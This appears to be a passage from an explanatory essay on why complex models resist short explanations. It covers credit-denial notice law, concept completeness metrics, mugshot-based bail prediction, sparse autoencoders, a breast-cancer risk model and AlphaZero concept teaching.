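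This affects what a doctor can tell a patient who asks why their score is high. A sum of thousands of small terms can't be explained by a short list of reasons. If the omnigenic hypothesis is right, most of the terms also have no obvious connection to the disease. A variant might matter only because it slightly changes the activity of a gene that influences another gene, and so on until the effect reaches a core gene. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises the question of what it means to call such a variant a cause.

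Geneticists broadly agree that common diseases involve very many variants, and some think the omnigenic hypothesis adds little to that. A contributor to *Challenges in understanding common disease* doesn't understand "the fuss" about it. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence*, a more recent paper, calls the model well supported, but its own hypothesis about diabetes rests partly on the model. There is also some doubt about how literally to take "omni". *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* says that most stretches of the genome contribute to height, whereas Yengo and colleagues found that the height-associated variants they identified clustered in about a fifth of it. If a great many genes matter but not nearly all, the doctor would still face much the same difficulty.

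A patient may not need to know why their genetic score is high. The same contributor points out that statins reduce heart disease, even though cholesterol levels and heart disease both depend on very many genetic variants. A doctor who can't explain a high score may therefore still know what to prescribe. Someone refused a loan has no comparable remedy, so they depend more on the explanation.

### Two thousand contributions to one refusal

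Ben, an American, applies for a loan from the bank whose model uses 2,000 features. We can compare each feature's contribution to Ben's score with its average among all applicants. We assume that these contributions are independent and that each follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. This is an extreme case, because real credit features overlap and some matter more than others.

Independent contributions partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. For 2,000 contributions, each with standard deviation s, it is s√2000, or about 44.7s. The bank sets its cut-off at the average score, and Ben is two standard deviations below it, so he falls short by about 89s, or 89 points if s is one point.

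Ben's four worst features together accounted for about 13 points, or 14 percent, of his shortfall. If he had been average on all four, the bank would still have refused him, because he would have been about 77 points short.

The table compares Ben with an average applicant and with Cara, who scored two standard deviations above the cut-off. The last two rows give the values to expect for someone with that score.

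| | Ben | Average applicant | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points above or below the cut-off | −89 | 0 | +89 |
| Features below average | 1,036 | 1,000 | 964 |
| Four worst features together | −12.7 | −12.5 | −12.3 |

Cara's four worst features are almost as bad as Ben's, yet she gets the loan. Ben is refused because he does slightly worse across the whole list, by an average of less than a twentieth of a point per feature.

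A longer list could explain the refusal. If Ben had been average on roughly his 36 worst features, he would have reached the cut-off. But 36 features are a lot to list in a letter, and a huge number of other sets of features would explain the refusal equally well.

The problem grows with the number of features. With 20 features of equal spread, the four worst would typically account for about 80 percent of a shortfall of two standard deviations. With 200 features, the four worst would account for a little over a third.

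### The letters American lenders must send

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, American lenders must either give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Selbst and Barocas write that these notices are meant to tell people that a lender has decided against them, teach them how to get a better result, and prevent discrimination.

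*Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. A separate law on credit reporting requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

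The comments also approve two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those at or just above the cut-off. Ben's bank has its cut-off at the average score, so both methods would select the same four features. The bank could send him a letter listing those four features, which account for 14 percent of his shortfall, and its method of choosing the reasons would comply.

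Soon after the law passed, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor imagined an applicant who falls one point short on a score with eight factors. Selbst and Barocas explain that improving any of the eight would have changed the outcome, so all eight could count as principal reasons. In Ben's case, improving any single feature would not have changed the outcome, so arguably none of them is a principal reason.

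The choice of comparison group can also change which reason comes first, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. The missed payment was the applicant's largest disadvantage compared with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, but the use of credit was the largest compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories.

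Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can also give conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the features an explanation names are enough to support the model's output, and another tests whether the output depends on them.

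Simple yes-or-no versions of those two measures give different results for Ben's letter. The letter passes the first test because the model still refuses him when the bank keeps only his four worst features and sets the rest to average. It fails the second because the model also refuses him when the bank sets only those four to average. The second test is better here because the first is too easy to pass. The model would also refuse Cara if the bank kept only her four worst features.

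### Federal guidance and its withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders could not use a complex model if that meant they could not give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. This would rule out a credit model that relied on something like S. It is less clear that it would rule out the formula used by Ben's bank, which understands the formula perfectly and can name four features that really did count against him.

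The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The circular had only interpreted the law, so lenders still had to give reasons.

The agency then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley lists three main changes, none of which concerns notices. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues still described the notices as a legal requirement.

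One of the changes does matter for people like Ben because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others. Federal credit rules therefore now provide less support for judging lenders by their outcomes, which Elanor Taylor proposed as an alternative to explanations.

Colorado will require lenders to disclose far more from 1 January 2027. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). If the law covered Ben's bank, he would receive 2,000 facts about himself and could check them for errors, but correcting one feature would rarely make up 89 points.

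### Grouping the features into themes

The bank could sort its features into themes, such as "late payments" or "length of credit history", and name those instead. With ten themes of 200 features each, Ben's four worst themes would typically account for about 86 of his 89 missing points.

The bank would do equally well if it grouped its features alphabetically, because the features in this example are independent and any ten groups of 200 would give the same result. The four themes cover so much of the shortfall because they contain 800 features. Coverage alone therefore can't show that a theme explains anything.

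Themes are more informative when their features belong together. If Ben's late payments on his credit card, phone and rent all came from the same shortage of money, "late payments" would describe something real about him. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's balance, credit limit and share of the limit used, because any two determine the third. They also show how treating overlapping features separately can mislead. If a model has two copies of the same record of missed payments, neither copy adds information once the other is known, even though the missed payments matter a great deal.

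Themes can also be too vague. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the agency has also withdrawn, considers a lender that cuts someone's credit because of the kinds of shops they use. It says "purchasing history" would probably be too broad a reason, and that the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop. Ben would have a similar complaint about a theme of 200 features, because he couldn't tell which facts to check.

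Themes may work better for genetic scores. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* notes that diabetes depends on blood fats, body fat and how well the insulin-producing cells work. A doctor might therefore be able to tell a patient that most of their genetic risk works through body fat. Many patients would be satisfied with that explanation, although the doctor probably couldn't say why that part of the score was high, because traits like body fat may themselves depend on thousands of variants.

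### Using a smaller model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should make important decisions with models simple enough to inspect, and that such models often lose little accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests several of them, including decision trees of limited depth and trees built by GOSDT, a method that searches for the smallest tree that works well. If Ben's bank replaced its formula with a tree of six questions, it could tell him exactly which answers led to the refusal.

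How much accuracy the bank would lose depends on its data. When features overlap, as they often do in credit records, a few can stand in for many. Selbst and Barocas report that credit models tend to rely on features with an intuitive link to default, such as past payments. Rudin's proposal is therefore strong for ordinary lending, and a bank that wants 2,000 features should have to show what the extra ones add.

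The proposal works badly when the information is spread thinly across many features. If Ben's bank kept 20 of its 2,000 independent features, the new score would correlate at only 0.1 with the old one. A height score based on a dozen variants would be similarly weak, however easy it was to read.

The bank also has to use the small model to make the decision. If it kept using the large model and took its reasons from a small one built to imitate it, those reasons could be wrong in Ben's case. The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

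### Admitting that there is no short list

The bank could also just tell Ben the truth:

> Your score was 89 points below our cut-off. We calculate the score by adding up points for 2,000 facts about you, and no short list of those facts explains the result. The four that counted most against you account for 14 percent of the gap.

Ben can understand this letter, and every sentence in it is true. It would stop him from spending a year improving four features and then expecting a loan. But it gives him no reason he could argue with, and he might suspect the bank was hiding something. Publishing the formula would let a consumer group or a regulator check the claim.

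American law is poorly suited to this letter. The letter probably wouldn't count as a statement of specific reasons if it didn't name the four features. If it named them but left out the 14 percent, it would satisfy the CFPB's comments on how to choose reasons, but it would mislead Ben about why the bank refused him. The comments don't require a lender to state how much of the shortfall its reasons account for, although any lender with a linear formula could easily calculate this.

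## Measuring how much nameable concepts account for

Ben's bank can work out that four features account for 14 percent of his shortfall because its formula only adds up points. A neural network's judgments usually can't be broken down into a simple sum like this. Researchers instead estimate how much familiar concepts explain by trying to reproduce the network's performance from those concepts alone and measuring how far the result falls short.

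### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call the result of such a test *completeness*. It is the share of a model's performance above chance that people can recover from a given set of concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If guessing gets 50 percent of cases right, the full model 90 percent and the concepts alone 70 percent, completeness is 20/40, or 50 percent.

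To measure how much nameable concepts account for, the researchers split a network at a hidden layer. The first half turns an input into a latent representation, and the second half turns that into an answer. They treat each concept as a direction in the latent representation and score each input by how far it points that way. Then they keep only these scores, train a small extra network to rebuild a latent representation from them, and feed the result into the second half. If the concepts contain all the information needed for the answers, the answers will be about as accurate as before.

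Testing concepts one at a time can be misleading, as one of their examples shows. In a medical version, a model calls a patient high-risk when an odd number of three signs is present, and each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. A doctor who knows only two of the signs can do no better than chance, because the third always determines whether the total is odd. The first two signs therefore have a completeness of zero, and adding the third raises it to 100 percent. So a very low score may mean that only one concept is missing.

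We can also apply the formula without examining the network's internal workings. Clinical measurements identified a person's sex in 77.9 percent of one set of retinal photographs, and a network identified it in 86.5 percent of another set. The completeness of the measurements would be (77.9 − 50) / (86.5 − 50), or about 76 percent.

That figure is unreliable because both accuracies have to come from the same cases, and the two studies used different photographs. The measurements came from 111 photographs of mostly young adults, and the network's test photographs came from middle-aged and older volunteers. At a London eye hospital, the same network was right only 78.6 percent of the time. Using that number in the formula would raise completeness to 98 percent without any new knowledge of the retina.

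### Mugshots and jailing decisions

In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict these decisions from mugshots alone. They don't claim that a face shows who will commit a crime.

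The mugshot network had an AUROC of only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Calculated the same way as completeness, the face alone recovered 45 percent of the predictable signal, but the figure was 27 percent when based on the share of variation explained. Because the same models can produce such different figures, a completeness score means little unless the measure used to calculate it is also reported.

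Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked how much of the network's predictions familiar concepts could explain. They used sex, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. They also included people's guesses about whom the judge would jail. Together, these explained 22.3 percent of the variation in the predictions, and sex alone explained 19.5 percent.

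The part of the network's predictions that familiar concepts didn't explain could have been noise. To check, the researchers tested how well the network predicted judges' actual decisions among defendants who were alike on all of those concepts. The relationship between predictions and decisions was only about a ninth weaker than among defendants in general, so the network had detected something else in the faces.

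Attention maps did little to show what in a face the model was using to predict jail. For a model that estimated age, the map highlighted almost the whole face. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained another network to generate realistic artificial mugshots. Their software then changed one of these faces step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while keeping the face believable. In one resulting pair, the predicted chances were 13 and 41 percent.

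Each of 54 paid online workers saw 50 such pairs, guessed which face the network rated more likely to be jailed, and got feedback after each guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40 percent mentioned grooming, using words such as "scruffy" and "shaved".

To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new model on pairs of jailed and released defendants who matched on grooming and skin tone, so it could not use either to tell them apart. They made new morphs and showed them to 52 people. About 22 percent of the comments described a heavy or wide face. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced.

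| Concepts | Share of variation in the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Sex | 19.5% |
| All familiar concepts and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" only | 6.0% |
| All of the above | 27.3% |

The two new features therefore added five percentage points and left almost 73 percent of the variation unexplained. The workers reached 67 percent with morphs, which made their task easier by exaggerating what mattered and changing little else. With real mugshots, other participants picked the person the judge had jailed only 51.4 percent of the time.

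### Guarding against inkblots

People can find a pattern in almost any pair of faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem. If they had studied the morphs themselves and come up with "well-groomed", nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from their own imaginations.

The researchers had people outside the team name the difference, and looked for agreement. Three assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the descriptions into groups, and a description counted only if at least two put it in the same group. Another 343 people then rated real mugshots for grooming. Their ratings were correlated with the network's predictions, which would not be expected if the people who named the difference had only imagined it.

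The researchers also tried the procedure on a feature they already knew, age, by morphing faces without telling participants what was changing. Participants picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The researchers also set aside about 19,000 arrests until a journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings held up when tested on them.

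These precautions make it likely that the network's predictions track grooming and heavy faces. But the procedure can only find features that people can name. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can't produce "whole new concepts that humans do not yet understand". "Well-groomed" is an old concept that people had overlooked in this setting. When the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned.

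### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Engineers can also design a model from the start to use only nameable concepts. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network scores the input on a fixed list of concepts, and a final step computes the answer from those scores alone. Ana's insurer could have its model score vessel width, the size of the optic disc and 20 other things an eye doctor can check, and set her premium from those scores. Completeness would seem to be 100 percent by design.

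It can be much lower, because a score may carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call *leakage*. The table shows how retinal factor S could leak through a score meant to describe vessels.

| Are the vessels wide? | Is there a lot of S? | Model's score for "wide vessels" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 |
| No | No | 0.10 |

A doctor who checked these scores would find nothing wrong, since every patient with wide vessels scores above 0.5 and everyone else scores below it. But the second decimal place shows whether the patient has a lot of S. If the final step is a small network, it can detect that difference of 0.02 and weight it heavily. Training rewards this whenever S helps predict claims. The insurer could then tell Ana, in good faith, that her vessels had raised her premium when S had raised it.

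The insurer could round every score to yes or no before the final step. This would stop the leak in the table, although the model might still learn to call borderline vessels "wide" in patients with a lot of S. A better check is to have a doctor fill in the concepts by hand, retrain the final step on those answers, and test it on new patients. Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time with its own scores, 70 percent with the doctor's, and 50 percent by guessing. The doctor's concepts then have a completeness of 67 percent, and the missing third is due to leakage, the doctor's mistakes or both.

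Leakage could also inflate the completeness scores of Yeh and colleagues. Their concept scores are graded numbers, and the extra network that takes them as input has 500 hidden units, so it may extract more information from a concept score than the concept's name would convey to a person.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

People who write a list of concepts can forget some. A *sparse autoencoder* takes its list from the network instead. It is a second model that learns to describe each latent representation as a combination of a few features from a long dictionary, and then to rebuild the original from those few. Researchers look at which inputs activate each feature and try to give it a name. The result has three parts:

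latent representation = features people can name + features they can't name + error

The error is the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Researchers can test how much it matters by running the network on the rebuilt representation and measuring how much worse its answers become.

Even a small reconstruction error may matter. An autoencoder could rebuild 98 percent of the variation in the insurer's latent representations and still lose S, because it learns to preserve what varies most, which may not be what affects premiums. Claflin writes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders can rebuild representations very accurately and still contain features that mix unrelated things, and that using them causes errors in the network's behaviour.

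Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading, and that people can study the neurons directly. For example, the neuron known for responding to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Neurons are the network's own parts, so a full list of them would leave no reconstruction error.

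Two other papers partly support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons they tested in each layer for each piece of text, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

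That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 models. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons therefore lack some of the information that helps identify harmful text, however easy they are to describe.

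*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent may conflict less than they appear to, since people can know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together.

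Neither figure measures how completely nameable concepts explain the model. If the 90 percent estimate applied to the 320 neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept, about 32 in each layer would still have mixed functions, and nobody has shown how much of the model's performance depends on those.

### Left-right differences in mammograms

One study compared a complex network with a simple concept on the same patients. The network, Mirai, predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. It had worked well at seven hospitals on three continents, but its developers couldn't say what it relied on.

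Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on collections that had images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the other side, and Mirai rated every patient low-risk. They then took complete examinations and replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. The predicted risk was consistently low, even for women with suspicious lesions. This is good evidence that Mirai uses differences between the left and right breasts.

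The researchers then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that one idea. It keeps Mirai's early layers, compares the two breasts location by location, and bases its score on the area where they differ most. The table gives both models' AUROCs and the completeness calculated from them.

| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 | 82% |
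| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 76% |

One concept recovered most of the network's performance. However, the two models' risk scores correlated at only about 0.7, so they shared about half of their variation. When the models disagree, Donnelly and colleagues can't explain Mirai's score beyond saying that it must depend on more than AsymMirai's comparison.

It is also debatable whether people can fully name what AsymMirai measures. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* notes that comparing the two breasts is an established part of reading breast images. But AsymMirai compares latent representations from Mirai's early layers, not brightness or shape. A doctor can see where the breasts differ most according to the model, but may not be able to tell how they differ. Donnelly and colleagues say their measure is related, but not equivalent,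 to the asymmetry radiologists look for.

Knowing which area produced a score is still useful. Mirai gives only a score, while AsymMirai also draws a box around the area behind it. In some women who didn't develop cancer, the box showed that a breast implant or poor positioning had misled the model.

### What a high score can hide

A set of concepts can match a network's performance even if the network doesn't use them. Google's retinal network predicted heart attacks and similar events with an AUROC of 0.70. For the same patients, predictions from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index scored 0.72. Those five facts therefore have a completeness of 110 percent, but the network may have relied partly on something else. Researchers have to intervene to find out, as they did with the Othello network and with Mirai's mirror images.

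Another problem is that anyone can raise completeness by adding more concepts. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds because they only wanted to show that the procedure worked. More features might have explained more, so the 73 percent left unexplained doesn't measure what people are unable to name. Researchers who looked for new ideas in the chess program AlphaZero had a similar problem because their novelty scores depended on which human games they used for comparison.

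A long enough list of concepts might bring completeness close to 100 percent and still, like Ben's 2,000 features, give nobody an explanation they could follow. A completeness score should therefore come with the number of concepts used and evidence that people can apply them consistently. For example, when two people rated how well-groomed the person in the same mugshot looked, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.14. Ludwig and Mullainathan reduced this noise by averaging several people's ratings, but a defendant who asked different people how well-groomed he looked would still get quite different answers.

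The biggest problem for someone like Ana is that completeness is an average and can vary between groups. In the AsymMirai study, AsymMirai's AUROC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.73 for white women, compared with Mirai's 0.77, and 0.63 for African American women, compared with Mirai's 0.69. Completeness was therefore about 85 percent for white women and 68 percent for African American women. These estimates are uncertain, but the left-right comparison may explain Mirai less well for some patients than for others.

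The share that nameable concepts account for can vary even more between individuals. The insurer might find that nameable concepts recover 90 percent of its model's performance and tell a regulator that the model is mostly understood. Even if that is true, S could still decide the premiums of a small number of customers. Ana scored 34 points more than a typical customer, and nameable concepts explain only 4 of those points (about 12 percent), all from her slightly wide vessels.

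## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure could only find features that people could name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find and teach concepts without naming them. They searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that humans seemed not to have, and taught them to four of the world's best players through examples.

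Google DeepMind's AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network estimates who is winning and how promising each legal move is. A search then plays out the promising continuations many moves deep and picks the line that ends best.

### What AlphaZero shares with human players

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's latent representations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed fastest.

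Less familiar concepts may be found in the deeper layers of such networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as "alien". Another possibility is that the deeper layers drop details the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

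Schut and colleagues also expected to find new concepts in AlphaZero's late layers. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of latent representations filled. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw board positions filled almost the same number (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so AlphaZero's games weren't simply more varied. The researchers treat the number of directions as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, but it is a very rough one because a direction may not correspond to an idea.

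### Finding a concept by comparing two lines of play

The search began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, so it would score about 61 points in 100 games against the other. The difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered. They reasoned that if AlphaZero chose a line because of some concept, that concept should be more present after each move of the chosen line than after the corresponding move of the rejected one. If the plan was to prevent something, the concept should be less present in the chosen line. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

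Here is an invented example in which the latent representation has only three numbers.

| After move | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 3) | (1, 5, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 4, 0) | (2, 6, 3) |
| 3 | (6, 5, 2) | (3, 4, 1) |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line after every move. The concept could therefore be the vector (1, 0, 0), which means "look at the first number and ignore the others". In general, the method looks for a vector v that solves

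minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ after every move t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the latent representations in the chosen and rejected lines, and v·z multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. (A solver has to demand some minimum gap between the two sides, or a vector of zeros would do.) Minimising the sum makes the vector *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

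Layer 19 represents each position with 16,384 numbers, so many vectors could separate a single chosen line of play from a rejected one. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branched off from the chosen line one or more moves later. They still had to assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the latent representation and that a single concept explains the plan. They acknowledge that neither assumption always holds.

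### The teachability filter

A vector that fits one position might not fit any others. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for *prototypes* of each candidate concept, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then tested whether a weaker network could learn from these prototypes.

The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, the researchers took the latest copy that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of test prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network's move choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. They trained another student on positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games.

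Students that learned from the prototypes did better on new prototypes than students that learned from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. But they also improved more than the other students on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have been good training examples for chess in general, and part of the gain may have had little to do with the concept.

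This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already picked up from a few examples. Their results therefore can't show that most machine concepts are learnable. Nor does the figure mean that 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Schut and colleagues tie it to their rule for choosing the student, and some rejected candidates may have been ideas that even weak copies already had, or vectors that fitted only one position.

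### The novelty filter

The researchers next asked whether each remaining concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild its vector from k of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from k of the main directions in human games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

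The filter is a weak test of what people know. The candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so the comparison favored AlphaZero's directions, and any positive margin was enough to pass. Human games also record only the moves that people played, so an idea that grandmasters understand but reject as too risky might look new.

### A queen that retreats

In one prototype, Black's king stands on f8 with a weakened defence, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. AlphaZero moves White's queen back to c1, on White's first row, to regroup on the other side of the board, whereas most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. The retreat takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

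Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies it. They didn't use labels with the grandmasters.

### Four grandmasters, 13 concepts

The four players are in the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and all hold or have held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

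| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published table lists 7 of 15 for the last player but a gain of only 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), lists an improvement from 38 to 44 percent for this player, which also fits 7 of 16.

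The players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the paper also reports that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With that split and that average, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is a good deal weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

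### Other reasons the scores might have risen

The study had no control group, so the players may have improved because they had warmed up or noticed what kind of puzzle they were dealing with. If the natural attacking move is repeatedly wrong, a clever player will stop choosing it, even without learning any particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that elite players should be harder to prime than weaker ones because they already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is reasonable, but the first grandmaster missed all 12 puzzles in the first round, so this habit was evidently not enough. The researchers used random positions as a comparison for their student networks but, oddly, had no such comparison for the grandmasters. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then tested them on the same final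 puzzles. They call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually good, but another move might be just as good. And a move that wins for AlphaZero may be a poor choice for someone who can't find the follow-up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) addresses this second problem in an experiment with 20 club players, comparing advice that assumes perfect play afterwards with advice that allows for human mistakes. Schut and colleagues could similarly have let the grandmasters play on from the final puzzles and checked whether they got better results.

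### Michie's test

The machine learning pioneer Donald Michie thought that an intelligent machine should be able to pass its knowledge on to people as well as outperform them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes the three levels of machine learning he distinguished in 1988. *Weak* learning improves the machine's own performance. *Strong* learning also expresses what the machine has learned in symbols that people can read. *Ultra-strong* learning makes people measurably better at the task than they would be after studying examples on their own.

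Ai and colleagues turn the last of these into a subtraction:

effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

The two averages come from two similar groups of people, both tested on new cases. The explanation can take any form, so AlphaZero's lines of play would count as one.

The grandmasters averaged 25 percent before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent on new puzzles afterward, but the study had no comparison group of similar players who practiced without the solutions. If such players had spent the same time on the first puzzles and then scored 40 percent on the new ones, AlphaZero's solutions would account for only 7 of the 22 percentage points. The study that trained ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's also lacked this comparison.

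The missing comparison might not favour the machine. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned simple two-player games with the help of machine-learned rules. They did significantly better than people who learned unaided when the rules were easy enough to take in and use, and significantly worse when the rules weren't.

Ai and colleagues ran a larger trial with a proper control group. Participants had to choose the first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, where the best test rules out about half of the possible faults. They then faced the same problem with blocked water pipes and with numbers in an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 controls learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly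 on any of the three tasks.

Among people who had started well, the short expert explanations seemed to help with circuits, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive. The machine-written explanations didn't help even these people, although language models acting as judges had rated them above hand-written templates from earlier studies, so finding out whether an explanation teaches anything requires testing it on people.

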